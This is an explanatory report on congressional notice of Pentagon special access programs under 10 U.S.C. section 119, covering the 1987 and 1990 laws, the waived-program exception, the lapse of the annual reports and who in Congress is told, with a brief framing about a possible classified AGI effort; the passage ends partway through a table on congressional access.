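# Advance notice to Congress of Pentagon special access programs, the waived-program exception, and a classified AGI effort

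## Special access programs and how Congress came to require notice

A special access program (SAP) is a classified U.S. government program with stricter access limits and safeguards than those for ordinary information at the same classification level. The Department of Defense uses SAPs to protect new weapons during development, sensitive intelligence work and certain military operations. Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code governs what the department must tell Congress about them. Since 1 October 1991, the statute has barred the department from starting a SAP until 30 days after the defense committees of Congress receive notice. A waiver provision lets the Secretary of Defense limit information about the most sensitive programs to the committees' chairs and ranking members, the senior members of the minority party.

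Congress wrote these rules with bombers and missiles in mind. They could also serve as a template for how Congress would learn of a secret government effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Whether they would work for that purpose depends on their details, many of which came out of a dispute over the defense budget in the 1980s.

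### What special access adds to classification

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. To see any of it, a person needs a clearance at the right level and a "need to know", which means that someone who already holds the information has determined that the person requires it for official work. Special access programs (SAPs) add further restrictions. Maroni (1989), in *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*, explained for the Congressional Research Service that a SAP may have its own clearance requirements, its own officials who decide on need to know, and a list of the people who have been given access. Nobody gets access on rank, title or position alone. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a policy organisation that follows government secrecy, adds that a SAP may also use polygraph tests and cover.

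Executive Order 13526, the December 2009 order on classified information, allows only certain officials to create SAPs: the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, their principal deputies, and anyone else the President designates in writing. Section 119 places its reporting duties only on the Secretary of Defense.

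In the 1980s, Maroni reports, the secretary of a military service or a deputy under secretary of defense could approve a SAP in writing. The requesting official had to explain why normal security procedures were not enough, and the number of people who needed access had to be small. Programs lapsed after five years unless the department established them again. By the time of a later Department of Defense regulation, which implemented the previous executive order, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense could create a SAP in the department.

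SAPs come in three grades of secrecy. The government may admit that an acknowledged SAP exists, though the details stay classified. The existence of an unacknowledged SAP is itself classified. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged SAP for which the Secretary of Defense has also waived the standard reporting to Congress. In the 1980s, the B-2 stealth bomber was an acknowledged SAP. The F-117A stealth fighter was unacknowledged until November 1988, although the press had long speculated about it and called it the F-19.

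"Black program" is an unofficial term that people have used loosely for anything with a classified budget. The scope of a single program also varies. A SAP may be an entire bomber or one guidance system inside an otherwise unclassified aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists also describes SAPs that contain their own compartments, sub-compartments and projects, which are in effect SAPs within SAPs. Maroni reports about 200 Defense Department SAP approvals in the late 1980s and warns that some of them covered several projects. A rule that applies when "a program" starts therefore leaves some room for argument over what counts as one.

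### The defense committees and the classified annexes

Congress authorizes and funds military programs in separate steps. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the annual defense authorization act, which approves programs, attaches conditions to them and recommends how much the department should spend. The Appropriations Committees, working mainly through their defense subcommittees, then provide the money. A program that is authorized but receives no appropriation has nothing to spend. Section 119 refers to these panels collectively as the "defense committees", so a notice under the statute goes to both the members who set policy and those who control the funds.

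Secret spending passes through both stages in classified annexes, which accompany a committee's public report or bill and contain the figures and recommendations it leaves out. The same programs may appear in the public budget books under an unexplained code name, such as BERNIE, an Air Force research program that Maroni cites. Any member of Congress could ask to see the annexes on the national intelligence budget, but a member's personal staff could not.

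Access to SAPs outside the intelligence budget was more restricted. The chairs and ranking members of four panels (the two Armed Services Committees and the two defense subcommittees of Appropriations) had access to all SAP data. Members of those panels attended hearings on the programs. Any other member had to apply to the chair of one of the panels, who made a recommendation together with the ranking member. The Pentagon, which ran the programs, made the final decision, though Maroni notes that it did not usually turn down a member of the four panels whom a chair had recommended. Staff had even less access. Her research indicated that no single committee aide had access to everything, while the department maintained that Congress collectively knew of every SAP.

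The Pentagon told Maroni's service that some SAPs had no funding line of their own. If the secret was an added capability on a known weapon, the department could pay for it out of the weapon's ordinary budget. A member who checked the budget line by line could approve the funds without learning that the capability existed, which is one reason a legislature benefits from separate notice of programs in addition to the budget figures.

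### The secret budget of the 1980s

The issue became urgent because spending on black programs was rising fast. The House Armed Services Committee calculated that it had grown eightfold between 1981 and 1986. The committee's chairman, Representative Les Aspin, said that the stealth bomber and the Advanced Cruise Missile accounted for a major part of it. The committee's underlying figures were secret, so outsiders could not check the calculation. Press accounts that drew on two independent research groups, the Defense Budget Project and the Center for Defense Information, put spending at $5.5 billion in fiscal year 1981 and the request for fiscal year 1990 at between $24 billion and $35 billion. The request was roughly four to six times the 1981 figure, over a longer period than the committee's.

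Maroni cautions that these totals overstate Pentagon spending on SAPs because they include some intelligence programs. She also notes that programs cost more as they move from development into production, so a growing secret budget need not mean a growing number of secret programs. The military services indicated that SAP funding was falling from 1987 to 1991. There was no authoritative unclassified total to check these accounts against. A steep rise in the first half of the decade seems well supported, but its exact size is uncertain.

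The committee objected to the secrecy of the money as much as to the amount. In 1986 Aspin and William Dickinson, the committee's senior Republican, argued that the Pentagon could declassify 70% of the funds under special access controls, and move the programs to a lower classification, without harming national security. Others in Congress suspected that officials gave programs SAP status to get around the acquisition rules and avoid scrutiny, or left the status in place to hide mismanagement. Representative John Dingell, who chaired the House Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee, disclosed that some contractors on SAPs had not filed all the financial reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission required.

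Other evidence favored the Pentagon, and some of it came from people with no obvious reason to flatter it. The Stilwell Commission, which reviewed defense security in 1985, acknowledged that officials could use SAP status to avoid oversight but documented no real evidence that they had. The Packard Commission on defense management praised how SAPs were run in general but conceded that not all of them were well managed. Aspin himself said that the "system of oversight has worked reasonably well". Some of the few staff with access argued that they reviewed SAPs more carefully than the other programs they oversaw. But only people inside the system could test such assurances, and the complaint came largely from people outside it.

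The Pentagon objected to wider disclosure because it believed adversaries could learn from budget figures alone. An adversary who saw a sudden rise in spending on sonar or lasers, for example, would learn where the United States was concentrating its research and perhaps that it had achieved a breakthrough. Officials also doubted that Congress could keep secrets, since its committees had no uniform procedures for handling classified papers. Maroni accepts that the budget argument has some force for programs whose existence the Pentagon denied. It is much weaker for the stealth bomber, which was already widely known to be a major weapons program.

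### What the auditors found

Auditors had been uneasy about special access for some years. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, had examined "carve-out" contracts in *Further Improvements Needed in Department of Defense Oversight of Special Access (Carve-Out)* (1983). The Defense Investigative Service, a Pentagon agency, normally inspected security at contractors' plants, but a carve-out contract left inspection to the military service that ran the program. The investigative service counted 63 such contracts in 1971 and 1,061 in 1987.

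Problems at Lockheed, the aircraft maker, showed what could follow from this. GAO compared two sets of classified documents at the company and reported its findings to a House subcommittee in *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986). The documents from ordinary classified programs, which the Defense Investigative Service inspected twice a year, were in good order. Lockheed managed the special access documents poorly and could not account for some of them, even though they belonged to the stricter category. Two weeks later, GAO wrote to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger about the need for Pentagon inspections of special access contracts, in *Information Security* (1986).

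The Defense Investigative Service then conducted a much larger survey, covering 101 SAPs at 607 contractor facilities. According to the House Armed Services Committee's account, which Maroni relays, a quarter of all contractors' special access operations had never been inspected, and another quarter had been inspected only once. The inspectors also found a "significant number" of programs that were illegitimate or unknown to the officials who were supposed to oversee them. A Pentagon official called that last finding "completely wrong", and the department gave a milder summary, saying that its policies were sound but its components had not yet fully put them into practice. The public never got enough information to judge the dispute over illegitimate programs, but the gap in inspections is damaging whichever side was right.

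Weinberger convened a panel to review the findings, and on 18 September 1987 he approved 40 of its 42 recommendations. The following month the House Armed Services Committee's investigations subcommittee held three days of hearings, which it published as *Security Administration of Special Access Programs* (1988).

Two further GAO audits appeared after Congress had legislated, though both were under way or expected before then. The more troubling one, *Special Access Programs* (1988), found that the Pentagon had no clear definition of a SAP, no central office that knew of all of them and, for what it called security reasons, no complete list. The Pentagon could not determine how many SAPs existed. Officials cited a program's sensitivity as grounds for special access without showing that normal security was inadequate, as their own rules required. The missing list was perhaps the worst of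 these faults for Congress, because the Pentagon could not assure anyone that it had reported every program when it did not know how many it had.

The other audit, *Special Access Programs* (Phillips and Sapp, 1989), sampled about 30 SAPs for weapons and equipment. Representative Barbara Boxer had requested it in March 1987 because she was concerned about unmonitored growth in spending. Oversight had improved, with eight Pentagon audit and inspection agencies now reviewing SAPs, up from two in 1978. But the Air Force and the Navy were not routinely sending the responsible deputy under secretary the annual reports that Pentagon regulation required, or telling him when they established and ended programs. GAO recommended a yearly report to the Secretary of Defense on organisations that broke the rules. The department preferred to report "as needed", and GAO replied that the long record of non-compliance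 showed that this had seldom happened. Since two of the military services were not routinely informing their own superiors, Congress had little reason to rely on custom for its information.

### The 1987 act: reports without a wait

Congress first required notice by statute on 4 December 1987, in the defense authorization act for fiscal years 1988 and 1989 (Public Law 100-180). Section 1132 of the act created section 119 of title 10 and combined two members' proposals. Boxer's amendment required a report on all existing SAPs, followed by annual notice and justification of new ones. Senator Lowell Weicker's amendment added yearly descriptions of each program, with milestones and costs. Maroni describes the Weicker reports as coming from the President, but the codified text assigns that duty to the Secretary of Defense.

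Separate provisions from Aspin covered three well-known programs: the stealth bomber, the Advanced Cruise Missile and the Advanced Tactical Aircraft. Congress said in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" statement that releasing their total costs, annual budget requests and general schedules would not harm national security. It also required regular acquisition reports on all three.

For SAPs as a class, the 1987 act required the Pentagon to inform Congress but did not make programs wait for that notice. The Secretary had to report new programs by 1 February each year, so a program that began in mid-February could spend money for more than eleven months before the report was due. The Secretary also had to report any change in a program's status as a SAP "not later than 30 days after the date on which the change takes effect", according to the original wording preserved in the amendment notes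 to the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* (1995). The Pentagon could therefore move an ordinary classified program behind special access controls and tell the committees up to a month later. Congress could still object and cut off funds in the next budget, but by then the program would already have hired staff, signed contracts and spent money.

This act also created the waiver. The later amendments listed in the Code did not change the waiver subsection, so private notice to chairs and ranking members predates the waiting-period rule by three years.

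### The 1990 amendment: notice first, then 30 days

Congress moved notice ahead of a program's start in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1991 (Public Law 101-510), which became law on 5 November 1990. Section 1482 added the notice-and-wait rule as subsection (f) of section 119. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, nobody may initiate a SAP until 30 days after the defense committees receive notice of it. The rule took effect on 1 October 1991, the first day of fiscal year 1992, which gave the department almost eleven months to prepare.

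Section 1461 of the same act replaced the after-the-fact report on changes of status with advance notice. The Pentagon must normally give the defense committees 14 days' notice before it changes a SAP's classification or makes classified information about it public. The section also added the full Appropriations Committees to the 1987 definition of the defense committees, which had covered the Armed Services Committees and the defense subcommittees of Appropriations.

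The Code's notes give no reason for the 30-day wait. The neighbouring 14-day rule probably came from a request that, Maroni reports, the Senate Armed Services Committee made in 1989. The committee wanted reports on reclassification because people involved with a program needed time to review and comment on planned disclosures. That argument concerns information leaving a SAP, so it does not explain a pause before a SAP begins. The general motive is better documented. GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) records that from the mid-1980s Congress repeatedly voiced concern about the growing number of SAPs and about the Pentagon's refusal to provide information it needed for oversight. The wait closes the gap that the 1987 act left open, as Congress presumably intended. It is less certain how much Congress hoped to do with the 30 days. The subsection does not require the committees' approval before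 a program starts, and it sets no procedure for them to object.

Dissatisfaction continued after the amendment. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system was "now adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support". The Federation of American Scientists connects this judgment with costly failures such as the Navy's A-12 aircraft. GAO's 1992 report was more favourable. It found that oversight within the Pentagon had continued to grow and become more centralised, and it credited pressure from Congress and other outsiders.

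The later Department of Defense regulation wrote the 30-day rule into the Pentagon's own procedures. It also required each component of the department to certify every year that it had no unreported SAPs or "SAP-like programs", or to explain any it had left out. This partly answers GAO's complaint about the missing list, though it relies on each component to report on itself. Under the regulation, an office could place a proposed program, called a "prospective SAP", under special access controls for up to six months while the Pentagon reviewed its application, and this period could be formally extended. During that time, the office could not spend direct funding on the program without the required notice to Congress, except for minor sums to maintain security. In some cases it could use transitional funds for associated work. Secrecy could therefore begin well before Congress was notified,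 because the 30 days ran before the formal start of a program that might already have existed in secret for half a year.

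## What section 119 requires and what its waiver covers

Most of section 119 sets out which reports the Secretary of Defense must send to the defense committees, when, and how much the Secretary may leave out. Only a few lines cover the 30-day wait. The waiver for the most secret programs applies to three of the reports, and its wording does not extend to the wait. Read literally, the statute requires the Pentagon to tell Congress before starting any SAP, even if it may withhold much of the information about it. Some accounts describe the law differently, and the Pentagon's current rules on what counts as a new program further complicate this reading.

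### The reports and notices

The text in the U.S. Code imposes five duties to inform the committees.

| Subsection | When | What the committees must receive | Does the waiver in (e) mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Annual report | By 1 March each year | The total request for SAPs in the President's budget. For each program: a brief description, the major milestones, the actual cost in every past year, the estimated total cost, and estimates for the current year, the budget year and the four years after it | Yes |
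| (b) New programs | By 1 February each year | Notice that the program is now a SAP, the justification, the estimated total cost, and any existing programs or technologies with similar technology or a similar mission | Yes |
| (c) Changed classification or declassification | At least 14 days before the change or announcement | A description of the change, the reasons for it, and notice of any planned public announcement | Yes |
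| (d) Changed criteria for SAP status | Promptly | The reasons and, if the Pentagon has modified the policy, the new provisions | No |
| (f) Notice and wait | At least 30 days before a SAP starts | Notice of the program, with no required contents | No |

The annual report under (a) mostly covers costs. It lists each program's actual cost in every past year and its estimated cost in future years, so a committee can compare successive reports to see whether a program is running late or over budget. If the President's budget lacks a full defense request because of multiyear budgeting, the report instead gives the amount Congress has already appropriated for the next year and any additional amount the President requests.

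The report on new programs, under subsection (b), is the one in which the Pentagon must justify special access for each program. It must also name similar programs that already exist, which guards against duplication, since the people running one secret program may not know about another. Subsection (b) defines a new program as one that no earlier notice and justification has covered, so a program that had run unreported for ten years would still count as new.

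Subsection (c) lets the Secretary miss the 14-day deadline in exceptional circumstances, provided that the notice still arrives before the change and explains the circumstances. The subsection covers programs that are already SAPs, but it does not clearly cover moving an ordinary classified program behind special access controls. The 1987 version covered such a move because it applied to any change in a program's status as a SAP. Congress would now have to learn of the move through subsection (b) or (f).

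Subsection (d) concerns the criteria for giving a program SAP status. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) replaced the Pentagon's main SAP directive in September of that year. If the new directive changed any of those criteria, (d) required the Secretary to promptly send the committees the new provisions and explain them.

The notice under (f) requires by far the least detail. A letter with a code name and a one-line description would arguably comply. Congress may have thought this was enough because a justification and a cost estimate would follow in the next report under (b). But that report could arrive many months after the program starts, and, as explained below, the Pentagon may no longer have to send it.

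### Whether the Secretary can waive the wait

Under subsection (e), the Secretary may waive any requirement in (a), (b) or (c) "that certain information be included in a report". The Secretary must first determine that including the information would adversely affect national security. Waivers must be made case by case, which seems to rule out a standing order for a whole class of programs. The Secretary must then give the withheld information and the justification for the waiver to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee.

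The waiver is narrower than the term "waived program" suggests. It removes information from a report and sends that information to fewer people, but the report is still required. The waiver provision does not mention the waiting period in subsection (f).

The obvious inference is that the Secretary cannot waive the wait, but taken alone it is only moderately strong. Congress wrote the waiver in 1987 and the wait in 1990, so the drafters of the later provision may have forgotten to update the older list. But they were working on the same section, since the 1990 act rewrote (c), one of the three subsections on the list, and renumbered the definitions to make room for (f). They left (e) unchanged.

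A parallel law gives the inference much more support. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has its own SAP statute, section 2426 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. *Congressional oversight of special access programs* follows section 119 closely and has the same 30-day wait. But its waiver provision has an extra sentence, under which the NNSA's Administrator "may waive the report-and-wait requirement in subsection (f)" if compliance would adversely affect national security. The Administrator must still inform the committees' chairs and ranking members and justify the decision to them.

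In October 1999, Congress enacted the NNSA provision, which gave the nuclear agency an express power to waive the wait. The same act amended section 119 to correct the name of a committee, but did not give the Secretary of Defense a similar power. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the omission was deliberate. The correction was clerical, and an earlier law on nuclear programs had contained provisions similar to the NNSA's, so the drafters may have copied an old text without comparing it with section 119.

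Congress also wrote an exception into section 119a of the U.S. Code, which governs alternative compensatory control measures (ACCM), Defense Department access limits on classified information that stop short of SAP status. The section also imposes a 30-day wait, but the Secretary may start a program early if waiting would cause exceptionally grave harm to national security, and must then notify the committees within 10 days. Since Congress wrote express exceptions into two neighbouring laws, it would be odd for a court to find an unwritten one in section 119.

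A more plausible contrary reading keeps the 30-day wait but reduces the number of people told about the program. On this reading, notifying a committee's chair and ranking member counts as notifying the committee, and the wait starts then. Subsection (f) does not require a letter to every member, and chairs commonly receive official correspondence on behalf of their committees.

If the waiver is supposed to hide a program's existence from most members, that purpose also requires (f) to permit leaders-only notice. One of the items the Secretary may withhold under (b) is the notice that a program has become a SAP. If the Pentagon had to announce a program to every member of a committee under (f), it would gain little by leaving the program out of its report to the same committee a few months later.

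The statute's wording favors notice to the full committees rather than to their leaders alone. Subsection (e) refers to the "chairman and ranking minority member of each of the defense committees", whereas (f) refers to the committees themselves, which suggests that Congress would have named the leaders in (f) if it had meant only them. The waiver would still be useful if the full committees received notice, because members could learn that a program existed without learning its cost, its milestones or how it worked. Even so, the argument from purpose is strong enough that the Pentagon could defend leaders-only notice in good faith.

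Both readings keep the 30-day period, so the Secretary may not start a waived SAP and notify the committee leaders later the same day.

### What the Pentagon's own rules require

Official practice is consistent with the 30-day wait applying to every SAP. The instruction that governed these programs for more than a decade, the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs (SAPs)* (2013), repeated the 30-day rule without an exception for waived programs. Officials who wanted a waiver had to attach a justification to the approval package, but they followed the same timetable as for other programs. The Deputy Secretary was to decide by day 180 after an office placed a proposed program under special controls. The congressional notice period then ended by day 210, which the timetable describes as the end of 30 days "without Congressional decision".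 That phrase suggests the Pentagon regarded the wait as a chance for Congress to intervene.

The instruction included a sample memorandum for GREEN TREE, an imaginary program that collected and studied foreign military car parts. Although GREEN TREE was an unacknowledged SAP, the sample included a request for the Deputy Secretary to sign letters notifying Congress under section 119(f).

None of this establishes who received the letters when a program was waived. An older Department of Defense regulation called for case-by-case reports on waived SAPs to "appropriate members of Congress". The Pentagon most likely notifies the committee leaders and then waits, as the contrary reading would allow, but the public rules do not confirm this.

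The Federation of American Scientists gives a looser account. Its summary of the 2013 instruction describes waived SAPs as "exempted by statute" from normal notification requirements and cites section 119(e). That subsection exempts information from certain reports and contains nothing about the wait. It therefore does not support the conclusion, which a reader could easily draw from the summary, that the Pentagon may start a waived program without advance notice. The description is accurate only if "normal" notification means the full reports to the committees.

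The current instruction, the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), does not settle the matter. It defines waived SAPs by reference to the "standard procedures for reporting to Congress" and adds that they "remain subject to congressional oversight". An oversight committee chaired by the Deputy Secretary reviews every waived program each year to decide whether it still needs that status. The instruction does not exempt waived programs from the wait, but it applies the wait to far fewer programs overall than the 2013 version did, as discussed below.

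### The lapse of the annual reports

According to a note in the U.S. Code, the requirements for annual reports under subsections (a) and (b) ended on 31 December 2021. The note cites section 1061 of Public Law 114-328, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017. If those reports no longer exist, the waiver that modifies them seems less important.

The repeal was part of a general cut in Pentagon reporting requirements. Section 1080 of *H.R. 1735*, a defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2016, allowed the Pentagon to stop sending a large class of reports two years after enactment. The version that became law kept this as section 1080, and Congress amended it the following year through section 1061. There is no sign that Congress singled out SAPs as a subject it no longer wanted information about.

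Congress can exempt a report from this kind of termination. A note in the U.S. Code (2018) records one such exemption, enacted in December 2017. But the notes to section 119 record neither an exemption for its annual reports nor a later law restoring them. The note on their termination still appeared in the August 2025 edition and in a copy of the Code from May 2026. The Pentagon's instructions also suggest that the annual reports are no longer required. The 2013 instruction set annual deadlines for submissions to the committees, 1 February for a list of SAPs and 1 March for the full report. The 2024 version refers only to congressional reporting requirements in general.

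A separate notice law in the U.S. Code is weak evidence that the annual reports are still required. It leaves out the Defense Department, which it describes as "required to submit reports on special access programs" under section 119. That description could refer to the annual reports, but it fits the reports under (c) equally well, and the termination note does not cover those.

The most recent defense authorization acts do not seem to have changed this. President Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025 as Public Law 119-60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. A copy of the U.S. Code checked to 12 August 2026 lists no amendment to section 119 after 2001. A delay in updating is unlikely to explain this, because the same publisher's copy of another section already included changes made by the 2026 act. But Congress could have restored the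 reports in a separate provision without amending section 119, and the list of amendments would not show that.

Congress' *H.R. 8800* (2026), the legislation for fiscal year 2027, was still a bill in the summer of 2026. The House Armed Services Committee reported it on 15 June, and the Code text of 12 August contains no change from it. Any amendment it might make to section 119 would take effect only if the bill became law.

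This evidence suggests that the annual reporting requirement lapsed at the end of 2021 and that Congress has not restored it. The Pentagon may still send the reports voluntarily. It also sends the committees classified budget material, and in its 2024 instruction it promises them any additional material they request within their jurisdiction. But a committee that relies on custom or its own requests is in a weaker position than one with a statutory right to a report on a fixed date.

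The Secretary's duty to inform the chairs and ranking members arises when the Secretary uses the waiver to leave something out of a report. If, because of the lapse, the law no longer requires the report, the Secretary has nothing to waive, and the duty to give the leaders the same information in private may never arise. Congress probably meant the waiver as a compromise that gave the committee less information but its leaders all of it. In that case, the law would guarantee the information to neither the committee nor its leaders. On a strict reading, the waiver now affects only the reports on changed classification under (c).

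The waived category is still in use even though the reports have ended. Under the 2024 instruction, it helps determine which members and staff may have access to a program, so the Pentagon appears to treat waived status mainly as an access restriction. That restriction now rests more on the department's own policy than on the reporting provisions it came from.

The termination note does not mention the wait in (f), which is a condition on starting a program, not an annual report. Subsection (f) is therefore now the main part of section 119 that guarantees Congress any information about a new SAP. It does not require a justification or a cost estimate, so it may guarantee little more than knowledge that the program exists.

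### What counts as a new program

A rule about starting a SAP depends on what counts as one, which is hard to determine because of how the Pentagon organises its programs. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction arranges them in tiers. "Umbrellas" at the top tier group similar capabilities. Each umbrella contains compartments, which may contain sub-compartments at the third tier and below. Under the instruction, every program at every tier counts as an individual SAP.

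Read literally, that definition would make section 119(f) very broad. Every new sub-compartment would count as a SAP and so could not start without 30 days' notice. Yet the instruction applies the 30-day rule only to new umbrellas, with no equivalent wait for compartments or sub-compartments, where most new work is likely to go. The drafters expected new umbrellas and compartments to be rare and told officials to place new capabilities in existing SAPs wherever possible.

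The mismatch seems to have arisen when the Pentagon changed its definitions. Under the Department of Defense's 2013 instruction, the top element was the SAP, and compartments were parts of it. A lower-level official could create a compartment within the scope the Deputy Secretary had approved, but a change of scope had to go back to the Deputy Secretary and then to Congress. Giving notice once, for the whole program, was at least coherent under those definitions. The 2024 instruction defines each part as a SAP in its own right but still ties advance notice to the top element.

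The Pentagon could argue that its internal labels don't determine what a statute means. Congress wrote (f) in 1990 with whole weapons programs in mind, and it might not have wanted a separate letter for each small compartment. This argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if umbrellas were comparable to the programs of 1990. An umbrella groups capabilities by similarity and may last indefinitely, so a notice Congress received about one years ago would reveal very little about a new weapon the Pentagon places under it today.

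Approval inside the department follows the same tiers. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may create an umbrella. The director of the SAP Central Office, who manages the system day to day, may approve compartments and sub-compartments if the department's senior working group on SAPs agrees. The department calls the sensitive details that a SAP protects "critical program information." But if that information is "new and novel," the Deputy Secretary must approve the SAP, whatever its tier.

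The exception should bring unprecedented projects to a senior official. But the instruction does not define "novel", and the department's own review bodies decide whether the term applies. The Deputy Secretary's approval also does not replace notice to Congress. The Central Office must notify the committees of changes to the information that SAPs protect, which could well cover a novel capability in an old compartment. But the instruction sets no deadline for this notice and does not require work to wait for it.

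The director may also add a new capability to an existing SAP with the working group's agreement. Under the instruction, such an addition does not necessarily change the program's scope. In that case there is no new SAP, even by the department's broad definition, and (f) would not apply. A faithful reading of the statute would presumably require notice if the addition were large enough to be a program in itself, but the text contains no test for how large that is.

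### When a program has been "initiated"

The statute does not define "initiated" either. The word could mean the first work on a project, the first money spent on it as a SAP, the first day of special access controls, or the formal approval. These dates may be months or years apart. For example, an Air Force laboratory might study a new sensor for three years as an ordinary classified project before anyone proposes to make it a SAP.

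The first of these meanings seems safe to exclude. Subsection (f) bars the Pentagon from initiating a special access program, so the relevant event must involve special access. Otherwise the Pentagon could never lawfully convert an ordinary project that had already begun. Choosing among the other meanings is harder, and the choice matters a great deal because of how the Pentagon brings projects into the special access system.

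Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, a component of the department, such as the Air Force, first asks the Central Office to create a "SAP project". The office gives the project a number and normally places it in the Transitional Repository, a standing umbrella for programs entering or leaving the system. Within 45 days, the component must submit a plan that describes the sensitive information, explains why ordinary controls are inadequate and proposes a permanent place for it. The working group then assesses the plan, and the project may join an existing SAP, become a new one or end. A project without a decision after 210 days moves toward termination unless it has a waiver of the time limit.

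Congress must receive notice 30 days before the Pentagon creates a new umbrella, but by then the project may have been in the repository for months. The instruction's glossary defines the "establishment" of a SAP as the "initiation of SAP protections", and it describes the repository as a place for SAPs during their establishment. If "initiated" has the same meaning in the statute, the Pentagon starts the program when it puts a project behind special access controls, and Congress should have received notice at least 30 days before that.

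The Pentagon can reasonably reply that a sensitive discovery may need protection at once, and that a month of weaker security while it notifies Congress could defeat the purpose of the program. Like the older regulation, the Department of Defense's 2013 instruction allowed special controls on a proposed SAP but limited spending on it to administrative security costs. A project already under way could continue on funds that Congress had appropriated for it. Under that arrangement, it was fair to argue that the program had not really begun, because nobody could use new money to expand it.

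The equivalent procedure in the 2024 instruction contains no such limit on spending. Other financial rules may still restrict spending, but without an express limit, the argument that a project in the repository has not yet started is weaker. The statute's wording gives the Pentagon some support, because subsection (b) refers to the "designation" of a SAP while (f) uses "initiated". The different word may mean that Congress cared about when substantive work started, not when special controls began. Even under that reading, a project in the repository that signed contracts and built hardware would be hard to describe as uninitiated.

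### If the Pentagon breaks the rule

Section 119 contains no penalty. It does not make late notice an offense, cut off a program's funds or direct the Pentagon to stop work it began too early. By contrast, the U.S. Code's notice law for agencies outside the Pentagon requires a 30-day wait and bars spending until the agency has briefed congressional leaders. A similar funding bar for the Pentagon appears in annual appropriations law, not in section 119.

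A lawsuit would face serious obstacles because federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, meaning those who have suffered a concrete injury of their own. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members of Congress lacked standing to challenge a law they believed reduced their institutional power. A committee member who never received a notice would probably face the same objection, since the statute requires notice to the committee as a whole. A committee or a whole chamber might have a better claim if a majority voted to authorise the suit. Members of the public would have an even weaker case, because the statute does not entitle them to notice.

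Somebody would also have to discover the breach. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 directive, the department's general counsel conducts a legal review of plans for new umbrellas, compartments and sub-compartments, which is a useful check before a program starts. After that, the directive limits how Congress might learn of a problem. Contractors may not give SAP material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from the Central Office's director, and department personnel must tell the office when they brief Congress. The Central Office, which is responsible for sending the notices, therefore also controls much of the information that could reveal a missing one.

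Congress's main sanction is its control of funding. The defense committees can refuse a program's next request, attach conditions to it or cut something else that the Pentagon values more. An official who expects to request funds every year has good reason not to mislead the committees. The threat is weakest for a program that draws on another weapon's budget or on money that Congress has already appropriated.

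## Who is told about a waived program and what they can do

The power to refuse money is useful only to members of Congress who know what the money buys, and very few know that for a waived program. The public rules are fairly clear about who those members are but include much less about what happens when officials brief them. The best evidence on these briefings comes from a secret program outside section 119, the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance after the September 2001 attacks.

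### How a program becomes waived

To grant a waiver, the Secretary of Defense must find, case by case, that reporting the information would harm national security. The U.S. Code then requires the Secretary to give the withheld information and the justification "jointly" to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee. The word "jointly" appears to rule out briefing only one party's leader.

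This standard is easy to meet because any adverse effect on national security is enough. By contrast, the law on ACCM lets the Secretary start a program early only to avoid exceptionally grave harm. The Secretary can grant a waiver without anyone else's agreement. The waiver statute requires no written justification and sets no expiration date. A chair who finds the justification weak can complain, but the complaint has no legal effect.

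The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction applies the finding to whole programs. It lets the Secretary designate "select" unacknowledged SAPs as waived if the standard procedures for reporting to Congress would harm national security, which denies almost everyone in Congress access to the entire program. The statute is about items of information, so under it the Secretary could in principle withhold a program's technical details from a committee and still report its cost. The instruction names only the Secretary as able to waive a program, although it allows the Deputy Secretary to give additional members of Congress access to a waived one.

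### Eight leaders or twelve

The definition of a waived program in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 119* covers twelve posts whose holders may be told about one: the chair and ranking member of the Armed Services Committee, the Appropriations Committee and the Appropriations defense subcommittee in each chamber. Accounts of waived programs usually put the number of people told at eight. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, wrote in 2013 that only "eight senior members" of the defense committees may learn of one.

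One person may hold two of these posts, since a senator can lead both the Appropriations Committee and its defense subcommittee. If that were true of both parties in both chambers, eight people would hold all twelve posts. The statute therefore normally allows for as few as eight people and as many as twelve.

The lower figure probably dates from the original law. Until Congress added the full Appropriations Committees in 1990, the definition covered only four panels, which had eight leaders in total. Some military rules still use the older list. The Air Force's *Special Access Programs* (2017) names the two Armed Services Committees, the two defense subcommittees, and the House and Senate intelligence committees, but not the full Appropriations Committees. If the Pentagon follows that list when it sends waiver notices, it may be leaving out up to four people who are legally entitled to them.

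The count can rise again if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense has designated a waived SAP as intelligence or intelligence-related. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, the chairs and ranking members of the intelligence committees may also have access to such a program, although Section 119 does not require this. Leaders in as many as sixteen posts could then have access.

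Under the instruction, the staff directors of each committee and one designated security manager also have access. If each of the eight bodies had its own majority and minority staff directors, up to about forty people in Congress could know of a waived intelligence program, and up to about thirty could know of any other waived program. The figure of "eight people" is therefore roughly right for elected members but understates the total number who may know.

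### Access to other programs and to waived ones

Waived status matters most to the other members of the defense committees, who would otherwise have access to all SAPs in their committee's jurisdiction. Section 7 of the same instruction sets out the rules for congressional access.

| Who | SAPs that are not waived | Waived SAPs |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs and ranking members of the defense and intelligence committees | Access within the committee's jurisdiction | The same |
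| Other members of those committees | Access within the committee's jurisdiction | Only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves |
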